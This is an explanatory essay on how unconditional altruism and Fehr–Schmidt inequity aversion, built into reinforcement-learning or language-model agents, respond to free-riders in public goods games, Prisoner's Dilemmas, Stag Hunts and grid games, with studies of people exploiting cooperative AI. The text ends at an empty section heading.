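# Unconditional altruism and fairness-based preferences as defenses against free-riders

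## Free-riding and two ways of caring about others

A free-rider is a group member who benefits from a shared resource without contributing to it. For example, a farmer may draw on a common irrigation canal but skip its yearly maintenance, or a fishing crew may overfish a bay while the other boats hold back. Economists call such a situation a social dilemma. Everyone is better off if all contribute than if nobody does, but each member is better off still if only the others contribute.

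Many shared goods survive, even though most economic models assume that people pursue only their own material gain, which would make most such goods collapse. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, note that many people vote, join unions and pay their taxes honestly even when it is against their material interest. One explanation is that people also care about what others receive. Economists have expressed this idea in formulas, which researchers have since built into agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to collect numerical reward in a shared environment.

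Two common designs are unconditional altruism and inequity aversion. Unconditional altruism adds a fixed fraction of the others' reward to the agent's own, whatever the others do. Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty for differences between the agent's reward and theirs. Both designs can produce the same behavior in a group where everyone contributes, so a free-rider is needed to distinguish them.

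Free-riding is distinct from selfishness. A selfish agent maximizes only its own reward, so it will contribute if free-riding would leave it worse off. Even an agent with quite generous preferences may free-ride because it expects too few others to contribute.

### The public goods game

The usual model of free-riding is the public goods game. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and chooses how much of it, g, to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays m to every player, including the players who put in nothing. Player i ends up with

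$$r_i = e - g_i + m\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

The marginal per-capita return, m, is the amount each player gets back for every unit contributed. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a meta-analytic study, states the standard restriction that m lies strictly between 1/n and 1. Because m is below 1, a player who contributes one unit loses 1 − m, but the n players together get back more than one unit because m is above 1/n.

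With five players, an endowment of 1 each and m = 0.4, a player who contributes its whole endowment gets 0.4 back and gives 0.4 to each of the other four. The group receives 2 in total from this contribution of 1, but the contributor ends up 0.6 worse off. Each player earns 2 if all five contribute in full and 1 if nobody contributes. If k of the n players free-ride and the rest contribute in full, a contributor earns m(n − k) and a free-rider earns m(n − k) + 1.

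| Free-riders (k) | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 5 | – | 1.0 | 5 |

Collective return is the sum of all the players' material rewards, and each additional free-rider lowers it by 1. A free-rider always finishes 1 ahead of a contributor, because it keeps its endowment and draws the same share of the pot. The temptation to free-ride is smaller, at 0.6. A player who stops contributing while the other four continue moves from 2.0 to 2.6, because it keeps its unit but loses the 0.4 that the unit would have returned to it. Much of what follows depends on whether an agent's preferences respond to the gap between players or to the player's own gain.

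A selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. This prediction roughly holds in laboratory games where players cannot punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt averaged over published experiments and found that 73 percent of subjects contributed exactly zero in the final round. The running example is also close to the games that experimenters use. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's punishment experiment, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss at length, had m = 0.4 and groups of four.

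### Two reward formulas

Write r for material reward, the quantity in the table above, and U for the reward the agent actually maximizes. Unconditional altruism is

$$U_i = r_i + w\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

and inequity aversion, in Fehr and Schmidt's form, is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The altruism formula is the older of the two. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, trace it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called the weight a "coefficient of sympathy" in 1881. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, while one with w = 1 values everyone's reward as much as its own and so maximizes collective return. Laboratory subjects seem to be much closer to selfish. Anderson and colleagues estimated w at 0.067 by fitting their model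 to data from earlier experiments. Their model also allows for a "warm glow", a pleasure in giving regardless of the good it does. The formula above has no such term, so its altruist values a contribution only for the rewards it produces.

The inequity-aversion formula has two penalties. Alpha multiplies the amount by which others are ahead of the agent (disadvantageous inequity, loosely envy), and beta multiplies the amount by which the agent is ahead of others (advantageous inequity, loosely guilt). Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalties from growing just because the group does. The comparison is self-centered, meaning that the agent compares itself with each other player and is indifferent to inequality among the rest.

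Fehr and Schmidt put limits on the two parameters. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and has beta = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At beta = 1, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar to shrink the lead, which they consider implausible, so they require beta to be at least 0 and less than 1. They set no upper limit on alpha. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so takes at least (1 + alpha)/alpha dollars from the other player, or 1.25 dollars when alpha is 4. They also assume that alpha is at least as large as beta, citing a 1989 experiment in which George Loewenstein and colleagues had people rank divisions of money between themselves and someone else. The subjects strongly disliked earning less than the other person and more weakly disliked earning more. Later evidence on whether alpha is at least as large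 as beta is mixed.

An altruistic contributor gains when a free-rider gets richer, whereas an inequity-averse contributor would rather see it poorer. In the running example, if one of the five free-rides, each of the four contributors earns 1.6. With w = 0.5, an altruistic contributor scores 1.6 plus half of the 7.4 that the others earned, or 5.3. An inequity-averse contributor with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.5 scores 1.6 minus a quarter of the gap of 1 between its earnings and the free-rider's, or 1.35. If the free-rider receives an extra unit from outside and nothing else changes, the altruist's score rises to 5.8 and the inequity-averse agent's falls to 1.1. If the free-rider instead loses a unit, the scores become 4.8 and 1.6.

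The inequity-averse agent is also indifferent to some things the altruist values. Its two penalties are zero whether all five players earn 2 or all five earn 1. It still prefers that everyone earn 2, because its own material reward is higher, but it puts no value on the other four being better off.

Fehr and Schmidt describe a bargaining game in which altruism and inequity aversion can lead to opposite choices. Several bidders compete to share a fixed sum with one responder, and the winning bidder may then cancel the deal, which leaves everyone with nothing. An altruistic winner never cancels, because that would lower other people's payoffs. An inequity-averse winner whose share is much smaller than the responder's may cancel to make their payoffs equal.

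The notation in these formulas varies between papers. Fehr and Schmidt write *a* for the marginal per-capita return. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of societies of language-model agents, uses m for the multiplier on the whole pot, which would be 2 in the running example, and divides it by group size to get the per-capita figure. Alpha is the altruism weight in Anderson and colleagues' paper and the penalty for being behind in Fehr and Schmidt's. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses alpha for both, depending on the preference. Its altruistic agents also weight the *average* of the others' outcomes, whereas the formula above weights the sum, so in a group of five a weight of 1 in that paper's notation is w = 0.25. From here on, m is the marginal per-capita return, n the group size, k the number of free-riders, w the altruism weight, alpha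 the penalty for being behind and beta the penalty for being ahead.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In the public goods game, a player contributes by picking one number, once. Most real dilemmas stretch over time, and the choices aren't labeled as cooperation or defection. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out that cooperating in such a game, called a sequential social dilemma, takes a sequence of actions.

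*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives three conditions for a social dilemma. Players must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than a cooperator earns when exploited by defectors. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (which the paper calls fear), when many others do (greed), or in both cases. The running example meets all three conditions. Each player earns 2 if everyone contributes, 1 if no one does, and 0.4 as the only contributor, and free-riding earns 0.6 more than contributing however many others contribute.

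They trained groups of five agents in two such games on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees the 15 by 15 cells around itself and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away, where waste collects. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples appear, and past a certain level none appear at all. Each episode starts with the river just past that level, so no agent can get any reward until somebody cleans. Cleaning gives no direct reward, and an agent can't eat apples while it is at the river. The contribution here is labor, and a free-rider stays among the apples while others clean. A cleaner benefits from its work only if it reaches some of the apples before the others eat them.

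In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. On each step, an empty cell has a 5 percent chance of growing an apple if at least three apples lie within two cells of it, 2 percent if there are two, 0.5 percent if there is one, and zero if there are none. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch therefore kills the patch for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents contribute by leaving some apples unpicked, while a free-rider picks everything within reach and lives off the patches that others have spared.

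Agents in both games have a fining beam. A hit reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss changes neither. Nobody receives the fine, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51 apples' worth. The firing agent loses 0.02 units of reward for each unit it takes from a free-rider, a ratio that can be compared with those in laboratory games.

To check that the games were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues disabled cleaning for some agents in Cleanup and blocked some agents from picking in sparse areas of Harvest, then trained the group and compared what cooperators and defectors earned. Both games met the conditions for a dilemma. Other researchers have since varied the set-up, so collective returns from different papers are not directly comparable. For example, Mohamed and colleagues run Harvest with seven agents and let every agent see the whole map in their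 main experiments.

Inequity aversion needs one adjustment to work in these games. Agents eat at different moments, and if they compared rewards step by step, each would be ahead on the step when it bit into an apple and behind a step later when its neighbor did. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade with time:

$$s_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, s_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here s is agent j's smoothed reward at step t, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1 that control how fast old apples stop counting. The smoothed values replace r in the two penalties. Altruism needs smoothing less because, apart from discounting, a weighted sum is the same whichever step each apple arrives on.

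Both designs require an agent to know the others' rewards. Hughes and colleagues let each agent observe everyone's smoothed reward. Mohamed and colleagues object that such a signal rarely exists outside a simulation, so their agents estimate it from the reward they themselves would have received in the other's position.

### What it means to be protected from a free-rider

Suppose again that one of the five players free-rides in the public goods game. The other four can *subsidize* the free-rider by continuing to contribute, *withdraw* by no longer contributing, or *punish* by giving up some of their own reward to lower the free-rider's.

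Players in the basic game have no way to punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt add a second stage in which all players see who gave what, and each may reduce another's reward by giving up c of their own reward per unit removed, with c between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5 and each of the four contributors takes 0.25 from the free-rider, the free-rider loses 1 in total and each contributor gives up 0.125.

| Response of the four | Each of the four earns | The free-rider earns | Collective return |
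|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidize | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Withdraw | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Punish | 1.475 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

Whether any of these protects the contributors depends on what protection means, and there are at least three candidates.

One is **parity**, meaning the agent earns no less than the free-rider. An agent that subsidizes earns a full unit less. Withdrawing achieves parity by bringing everyone down to 1. The punishment in the table falls just short, leaving the agent with 1.475 and the free-rider with 1.6. If each contributor imposed a slightly heavier fine of about 0.29, all five players would earn roughly 1.46.

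Another is the **floor**, which requires that the agent earn no less than it would have if nobody had cooperated, here 1. Even the subsidizers meet it, earning 1.6. They would still meet it with two free-riders but not with three. A contributor stays above the floor as long as m(n − k) exceeds 1. An altruist can be exploited in the sense of parity and still be better off than in a group where nobody contributes.

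The last is **deterrence**, where the free-rider earns less than it would have by contributing. The benchmark is now the 2 it would have earned that way, so the others have to take more than 0.6 from it. The punishment in the table leaves the free-rider with 1.6, which is less than 2 but still slightly more than the punishers earn.

Withdrawing also deters free-riding, but only if the free-rider can expect it. In a single round where everyone chooses at once, nobody can react to the others' choices. Over many rounds they can, and tit-for-tat relies on this in the repeated two-player version of the dilemma, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich list its ability to avoid exploitation separately from the incentive it gives the partner to cooperate, and a strategy can have the first without the second. A player who never contributes is never behind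 anyone and never earns less than 1, so it is guaranteed parity and the floor. But it doesn't deter free-riding, since each of the other four still gains 0.6 by keeping its endowment.

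## Why a fixed weight on others' reward subsidizes free-riders

An unconditional altruist keeps paying for a free-rider because, in the public goods game, nothing the free-rider does changes what a contribution is worth to the altruist. One more unit in the pot costs the altruist 1 − m and pays m to each of the other n − 1 players, whose gains the altruist multiplies by w. It contributes the unit if

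$$w \ge \frac{1-m}{(n-1)\,m}$$

With five players and m = 0.4, the threshold for w is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Each unit contributed changes the altruist's score by the same amount, so an altruist whose w is above the threshold contributes its whole endowment, and one whose w is below it contributes nothing. At w = 0.5, a full contribution raises the altruist's score by 0.2.

The other players' contributions don't appear in the rule because they change the altruist's score by the same amount whether or not it contributes. If an altruist with w = 0.5 learns that one of its groupmates gives nothing, it keeps contributing because doing so still gains it 0.2. It values the 0.4 that reaches the free-rider as much as the 0.4 that reaches a fellow contributor. It also won't give up any of its own reward to fine the free-rider, since a fine lowers a reward that it values.

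Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, derive the same threshold another way. They calculate what fraction of the group's total reward must be added to every player's payoff to make the best outcome for the group stable, meaning that no player can do better by changing its choice alone. For the public goods game, this fraction is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1), where c is the multiplier on the whole pot, or mn in the notation used here. In the running example, c is 2 and the fraction is 0.6. Because the group's total includes the player's own reward, adding a fraction a of it is equivalent to setting w = a/(1 + a), which here is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375 again.

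The effect of group size on the required w depends on what is held fixed. With the multiplier on the pot fixed at 2, the required w rises from 0.375 in a group of five to 0.44 in a group of ten, because each player gets back a smaller share of what it puts in. With m fixed at 0.4, the required w falls from 0.375 to 0.17, because each contributed unit benefits twice as many people. Anderson and colleagues estimated w = 0.067 for laboratory subjects, and at m = 0.4 an altruist with that weight contributes only if the group has at least 24 members.

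### Weighting the sum or the average

A designer who weights the others' average reward instead of their sum gets a much less generous agent from the same weight. One contributed unit raises the others' average by only m, so the threshold becomes (1 − m)/m, which is 1.5 in the running example. An agent that weights the others' average equally with its own reward therefore contributes nothing, because it would give up 0.6 to raise that average by 0.4. The threshold also doesn't depend on group size, so such an agent is no more willing to contribute when its contribution helps a hundred people than when it helps four.

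Researchers have written the altruist's formula in several other ways, and Apt and Schäfer show how to convert between most of them. Every row of this table describes the same agent, which behaves the same way in the running example.

| What the agent maximizes | Weight at which it starts to contribute |
|---|---|
| Own reward + weight × sum of the others' rewards | 0.375 |
| Own reward + weight × average of the others' rewards | 1.5 |
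| Own reward + weight × group total | 0.6 |
| (1 − weight) × own reward + weight × sum of the others' rewards | 0.27 |
| (1 − weight) × own reward + weight × group average | 0.75 |

An altruism weight in a paper therefore means little unless the reader also knows which formula it belongs to and how large the group was. Choosing between the sum and the average is also a design decision. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that an agent that weights the sum will, in a large enough group, ignore its own reward for the common good. They used the average in their own five-player game.

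### What the altruist earns

Now suppose that k of the five players are selfish and the rest are altruists with w = 0.5. The selfish players contribute nothing and the altruists contribute everything, so each altruist earns the same as any contributor alongside k free-riders. The last two columns give the score that an altruist maximizes, first if it contributes and then if it is the only altruist to stop.

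| Free-riders (k) | Each altruist earns | Altruist's score if it contributes | Altruist's score if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The altruist's score falls by 0.7 with each additional free-rider, but contributing beats stopping by 0.2 in every row.

Altruists who contribute never earn as much material payoff as a free-rider, and their contributions never deter a free-rider. With three or more free-riders, the altruists' material payoff also falls below the floor of 1.

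The lone altruist in the last row isn't making a mistake by its own standard. It gives up 0.6 and the four free-riders gain a total of 1.6, which at w = 0.5 outweighs its own loss. Collective return rises from 5 to 6. Whether this is a defect depends on what the agent is for. Someone who wants the group to prosper may be happy with this behavior, but someone who deploys an agent to look after their own interests probably won't be.

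### When the altruist does respond to defection

In the public goods game, a contribution costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the others 1.6 no matter what anyone else has done, so the altruist ignores what others do. In other games, the cost and benefit change with the other player's choice, so a fixed weight can make the altruist's behavior depend on that choice, sometimes in a perverse way.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with commonly used payoffs, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

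| The other player | Altruist's score if it cooperates | Altruist's score if it defects | It cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5 | w ≥ 2/3 |
| Defects | 5w | 1 + w | w ≥ 1/4 |

An agent that puts a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 on the other player's reward cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator. This is the opposite of what most people would want from a cooperative agent. It happens because helping a defector takes a smaller sacrifice and gives a larger benefit. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3.

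The payoff table in Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, yields cut-offs for cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma. T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. An agent that puts weight w on the other player's reward cooperates with a defector if w is at least (P − S)/(T − P), and with a cooperator if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). The cut-off for defectors is lower when greed, T − R, is larger than fear, P − S. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so the agent starts cooperating with defectors at a lower weight than with cooperators.

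If fear is larger than greed, the order of the cut-offs reverses. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, greed is 1 and fear is 2. The cut-offs are again 1/4 and 2/3, but 1/4 now applies against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. It behaves like a conditional cooperator, a player who contributes if enough others do, although its formula contains no term for reciprocity. In the running public goods game, greed and fear are both 0.6, so there is only one cut-off and the altruist's choice never depends on what the others do.

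One moderate altruist can also exploit another. If both have w = 0.5 in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, each prefers to defect when the other cooperates and to cooperate when the other defects. In one stable outcome, one always cooperates and gets 0 while the other always defects and gets 5.

In practice an agent often has to guess what the other player will do. With w = 0.5 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent cooperates only if it thinks the other player's probability of cooperating is at most 2/3, so more trust makes it less cooperative. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, it cooperates only if it thinks that probability is at least 1/3. Hashidate shows that in games like the second, where fear outweighs greed, players who are unsure how altruistic the others are can end up with either full cooperation or none, even with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how common altruism is.

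### Diminishing returns

Many shared goods also have diminishing returns. The first day of work on an irrigation canal clears the worst blockage, and the tenth makes little difference. In these cases an altruist reacts to free-riders by contributing more.

Suppose that a pot of size G pays each player 0.9G − 0.08G² instead of 0.4G. Each player's return on an additional unit is then 0.9 when the pot is empty and falls steadily to 0.1 when it holds all five endowments. This return is always below 1, so a selfish player still contributes nothing. An altruist also counts the return to each of the four others, weighted by w, so it keeps contributing as long as the return on the next unit, multiplied by 1 + 4w, is more than 1. At w = 0.25, it contributes until the return has fallen to 0.5, which happens when the pot holds 2.5 units, no matter who contributed them. If the altruists split the contributions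 evenly, the results are as follows.

| Free-riders (k) | Each altruist contributes | Size of the pot | Each altruist earns | Each free-rider earns | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.25 | – | 11.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 1.92 | 2.75 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.48 | 2.48 | 10.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 8.10 |

The altruists replace every unit that the first two free-riders withhold, so collective return stays the same even though the altruists' own earnings drop from 2.25 to 1.92. With a third free-rider, the altruists run out of endowment and the pot shrinks.

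Free-riding is also more attractive here than it would be if the others didn't react. When one of five altruists stops contributing its 0.5, it would lose 0.27 of its return from the smaller pot if the other four kept their contributions the same, for a net gain of 0.23. Because the other four refill the pot, the defector gains the full 0.5, more than twice as much.

Altruists with different weights don't contribute equally either. The one with the highest w wants the largest pot, so it keeps contributing after the others are satisfied. If it has enough to fill the pot to that level alone, the others contribute nothing. These less altruistic agents look like free-riders, although each would contribute if the pot were small enough.

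Even with no free-riders, the altruists in this example stop contributing too early. Collective return is highest when the pot holds about 4.4 units, and only agents with w = 1 would fill it that far. Apt and Schäfer find a similar result for the tragedy of the commons, where players choose how much to take from a shared resource. Adding a finite fraction of the group total to each player's payoff never makes the best outcome stable in that game, so any w below 1 is too low.

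*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) proves that when a large population chooses between two options, adding altruists to a selfish group can lower total welfare only if welfare is a convex function of how the population divides between the options. Convexity here roughly means that each additional person choosing an option adds more than the last. If welfare is concave, altruists can only help. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, if a fraction x of a large population cooperates and players meet at random, the average reward is 1 + 3x − x², which is concave. So moderate altruists who help defectors in this dilemma are being taken advantage of, but they don't lower the population's total welfare.

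### A fixed preference is not a fixed strategy

The argument so far assumes that the altruist considers only the current round. A fixed weight on others' reward sets an agent's objective but does not dictate its actions. In a repeated game, an altruist that looks ahead may withhold help to change how others behave, so a fixed weight does not always make an agent exploitable.

In the linear game with four altruists at w = 0.5 and one free-rider, each altruist scores 5.3 per round by contributing. If all four stop for one round, everybody earns 1 and each altruist scores 3.0, a loss of 2.3. If the free-rider then starts contributing, each altruist scores 6.0 in every later round, 0.7 more than before, so the gains exceed the loss after four rounds. The altruists strike out of concern for the group rather than resentment, because five contributors produce more for everyone, including the former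 free-rider, who would earn 2.0 instead of the 1.0 it gets during the strike.

This faces two serious obstacles, the first of which is credibility. A selfish player will keep contributing only if it expects the altruists to strike again whenever it stops, and striking always lowers an altruist's score in that round. If everybody knows which round is the last, the altruists will contribute in that round regardless, as the threshold rule requires. A selfish player that knows this has no reason to behave in the round before, so striking in that round achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fully rational altruists with a known end date are thus exploited in every round. Open-ended games are different. As Peysakhovich and Lerer note for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who can condition on earlier rounds can sustain mutual cooperation that would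 not be stable in a single round. A free-rider that learns by trial and error might also respond to a strike even when the end date is known, because it reacts to experience and doesn't reason backward from the last round.

The other obstacle is that the altruist must account for how its own behavior affects the free-rider's, and many learning agents don't. In the standard approach that Peysakhovich and Lerer describe, each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its environment and optimizes its own reward. An altruist trained this way can't learn that withholding today would make the free-rider contribute tomorrow. It learns only that withholding lowers the others' reward now, so it behaves much like the one-round altruist in the tables above. Researchers have built agents that explicitly model how their partners learn, and Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest combining this modeling with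 simpler methods such as altruistic reward.

Roughly speaking, short-sighted altruists are exploitable in games with greed. An altruist with foresight can partly protect itself, but only in repeated games against partners that respond, and this protection is a side effect of trying to raise everyone's reward. If the free-rider can't learn, the far-sighted altruist goes back to contributing.

### Where one altruist changes the group

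An altruist can also change others' behavior without threats if the game gives players no incentive to exploit a cooperator. The standard example is the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Hunting together gives each player the highest reward, foraging gives a safe, middling one, and hunting alone gives the lowest. Neither player gains by abandoning a partner who hunts, so neither has an incentive to free-ride. The only reason not to hunt is fear that the other player won't.

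Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what happens if a designer controls only one of the agents and makes it altruistic. Their "prosocial" agent gives equal weight to its own reward and its partner's, which corresponds to w = 1. In their simplest experiment, hunting together paid 2 to each player, foraging paid 1 regardless of what the partner did, and the payoff for hunting alone varied. If hunting alone pays −2, a selfish player will hunt only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its partner will too. The prosocial player needs to be only 37.5 percent sure, because it also counts the harm it would do by leaving its partner to hunt alone. With these payoffs for hunting together and foraging, caring equally about both players halves the confidence required, whatever hunting alone pays.

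Once the prosocial agent hunts more often, hunting also becomes the better choice for its selfish partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that as either player becomes more altruistic, two learners end up hunting together from a wider range of starting beliefs. In their simulations of pairs, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The altruist's long-run reward also rose, so even a designer who cared only about that agent's reward could have a reason to make it altruistic.

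The effect of prosocial agents weakened in bigger groups. In one experiment, five agents on a network each played the Stag Hunt with their neighbors. When one agent sat at the center, connected to all the others, making it prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When every agent was connected to every other, a single altruist made little difference. In another five-player game, each agent chose how much effort to put in, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. Agents coordinated poorly in this game even when all five were prosocial.

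Results in more complex games were mixed. In a small grid game where players could pick plants early for themselves or wait so that both benefited, making one agent prosocial helped, because a selfish partner easily learned to wait once the other did. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, it helped little. The stag chased whichever agent was closer, so an agent exploring at random usually ran into it alone, and even a prosocial agent learned to stay away.

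Peysakhovich and Lerer write that these benefits don't carry over to every game. In a social dilemma with greed, they write, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, and if the partner can't adapt, the agent does better by being selfish. The public goods game is such a dilemma, because a selfish player gains 0.6 by not contributing, however reliably the altruists contribute. The altruists' example can reassure a fearful partner, but it can't by itself stop a greedy one from free-riding.

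### Always-contributing agents among language models

Some free-riders are not strictly selfish, though. If the other players are conditional cooperators, an agent that always contributes might lead them to contribute too, even in a game with greed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, with groups of ten agents playing a public goods game for ten rounds. In each group, zero, one or two agents were simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round, and the rest were language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3). Each unit contributed paid 0.3 to every player. Under these rules, a short-sighted altruist with w of at least 0.26 would contribute, so the programs behaved like one.

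Unlike in the running example, players carried their wealth over from round to round. In half of the sessions the agents saw each individual's contribution, and in the other half they saw only the group average. The researchers ran three sessions for each combination of conditions, 108 in total.

Without the programs, the language models' contributions typically started at about 55 percent of their wealth and then fell, by a baseline estimate of about 3 percentage points per round. Adding one program that always contributed roughly canceled the decline, and adding two produced a slight increase. Letting agents see individual contributions had about as much effect as adding one program. Purely selfish players would not have reacted this way, so the models were responding at least partly to what others did.

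The programs were still subsidizing the models. For example, if two programs contribute all 10 of their tokens in the first round and eight language models contribute 5.5 each, the pot holds 64 tokens and each player receives 19.2. Each program finishes the round with 19.2 tokens and each model with 23.7, so the models start the next round ahead.

Hu and colleagues asked each model to predict the average contribution of the others. With more always-contributing programs in the group, the models gave less relative to their own predictions, which the paper calls strategic free-riding and interprets as a greater willingness to exploit the group. This may be too harsh, because the measure changes even when no model changes its behavior. If every model gives 50 percent, replacing two of an agent's nine groupmates with programs that give 100 percent raises the average of the nine from 50 to 61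 percent. A model that correctly predicts this and still gives 50 percent appears to have started free-riding, although it gives as much as before. A fairer reading is that the models didn't raise their own contributions as much as the programs raised the average.

The evidence that the effect didn't last is firmer. In an eleventh round, the researchers told each model that it was playing once with nine strangers and no always-contributing programs. Models that had spent ten rounds with the programs did not contribute significantly more than those that hadn't, except GPT-4.1, which gave more if it had played with two programs and individual contributions had been visible. Contributions depended more on the model than on its history. Gemini-2.5-Flash remained generous, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens out of 10, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. All three are 2024 or 2025 models that their developers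 have since replaced, so the differences between them may not carry over to current systems.

Some language models may be close to unconditional cooperators. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI partner, describes earlier experiments in which language models cooperated at high rates, often unconditionally or by playing tit-for-tat. How much they cooperated hardly depended on the payoffs or on how likely the game was to continue. The short-sighted altruist should also ignore how long the game is likely to last, but it should respond to the payoffs, since the threshold depends on them. These models may cooperate out of habit, without putting a stable weight on the other player's reward.

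### People and benevolent machines

People take advantage of cooperative machines. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which participants played for money against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, and the researchers told participants in the main experiments that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

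The clearest evidence comes from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player to choose the outcome. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. After being trusted, 75 percent of participants chose the equal split with a person, but only 34 percent did with an AI. These participants knew their partner had already cooperated, so they weren't defecting out of fear. They had also expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would (83 and 79 percent).

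In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49 percent of participants cooperated with a person and 36 percent with an AI. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperator would have cost them money, the difference was small and not statistically significant (86 and 80 percent). So participants cooperated with the AI when that paid more and exploited it when exploitation paid more, roughly as a selfish agent would, rather than simply trying to beat it. In another game, designed so that the partner's cooperation was an act of pure kindness, participants who exploited an AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a person.

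Taking an AI's points may harm nobody, since an AI has no use for money. The researchers partly addressed this in follow-up experiments in which some participants learned that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. Participants still exploited it in the Trust game, though the effect was weaker in Chicken, another game with a temptation to defect. The researchers acknowledge that earning money for an institution isn't the same as earning it for a particular person. People might treat an AI more fairly if it plainly acted for somebody else.

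In the Trust game, a fixed altruism weight can lead an AI in the first player's position to trust people even when this lowers its own earnings. If 34 percent of people reciprocate, trusting them earns the AI 24 points on average, compared with 30 for ending the game. A selfish AI that knew this would end the game. An altruistic AI would trust them anyway if its weight were above about 0.1, and if its weight were above 3/7 it would trust even somebody certain to take all 100 points. At the 75 percent rate that people showed towards each other, trusting earns 52 points, so even a selfish AI would trust them.

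Exploitation on this scale may not be universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 participants in Japan and compared them with the American participants from the 2021 paper. They had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than Americans did. In the Trust game, 66 percent of Japanese second players reciprocated a person's trust and 56 percent reciprocated an AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rates were 41 and 42 percent. Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

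With about a hundred participants or fewer in each group, the Japanese study could easily have missed a modest tendency to exploit the AI. Across the two games, 61 percent of participants cooperated with an AI that they knew or expected to cooperate, compared with 69 percent for a person. The difference between the countries in the Trust game is harder to attribute to chance. At Japan's 56 percent, trusting the second player earns the AI 39 points on average, so an AI that maximizes only its own reward should trust Japanese participants and not American ones. But the American data are the original 2021 results, and the researchers collected the Japanese data that summer, before ChatGPT made conversation with AI systems an everyday experience. Neither is good evidence of how people in either country would treat a cooperative AI today.

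## When inequity aversion makes an agent withdraw

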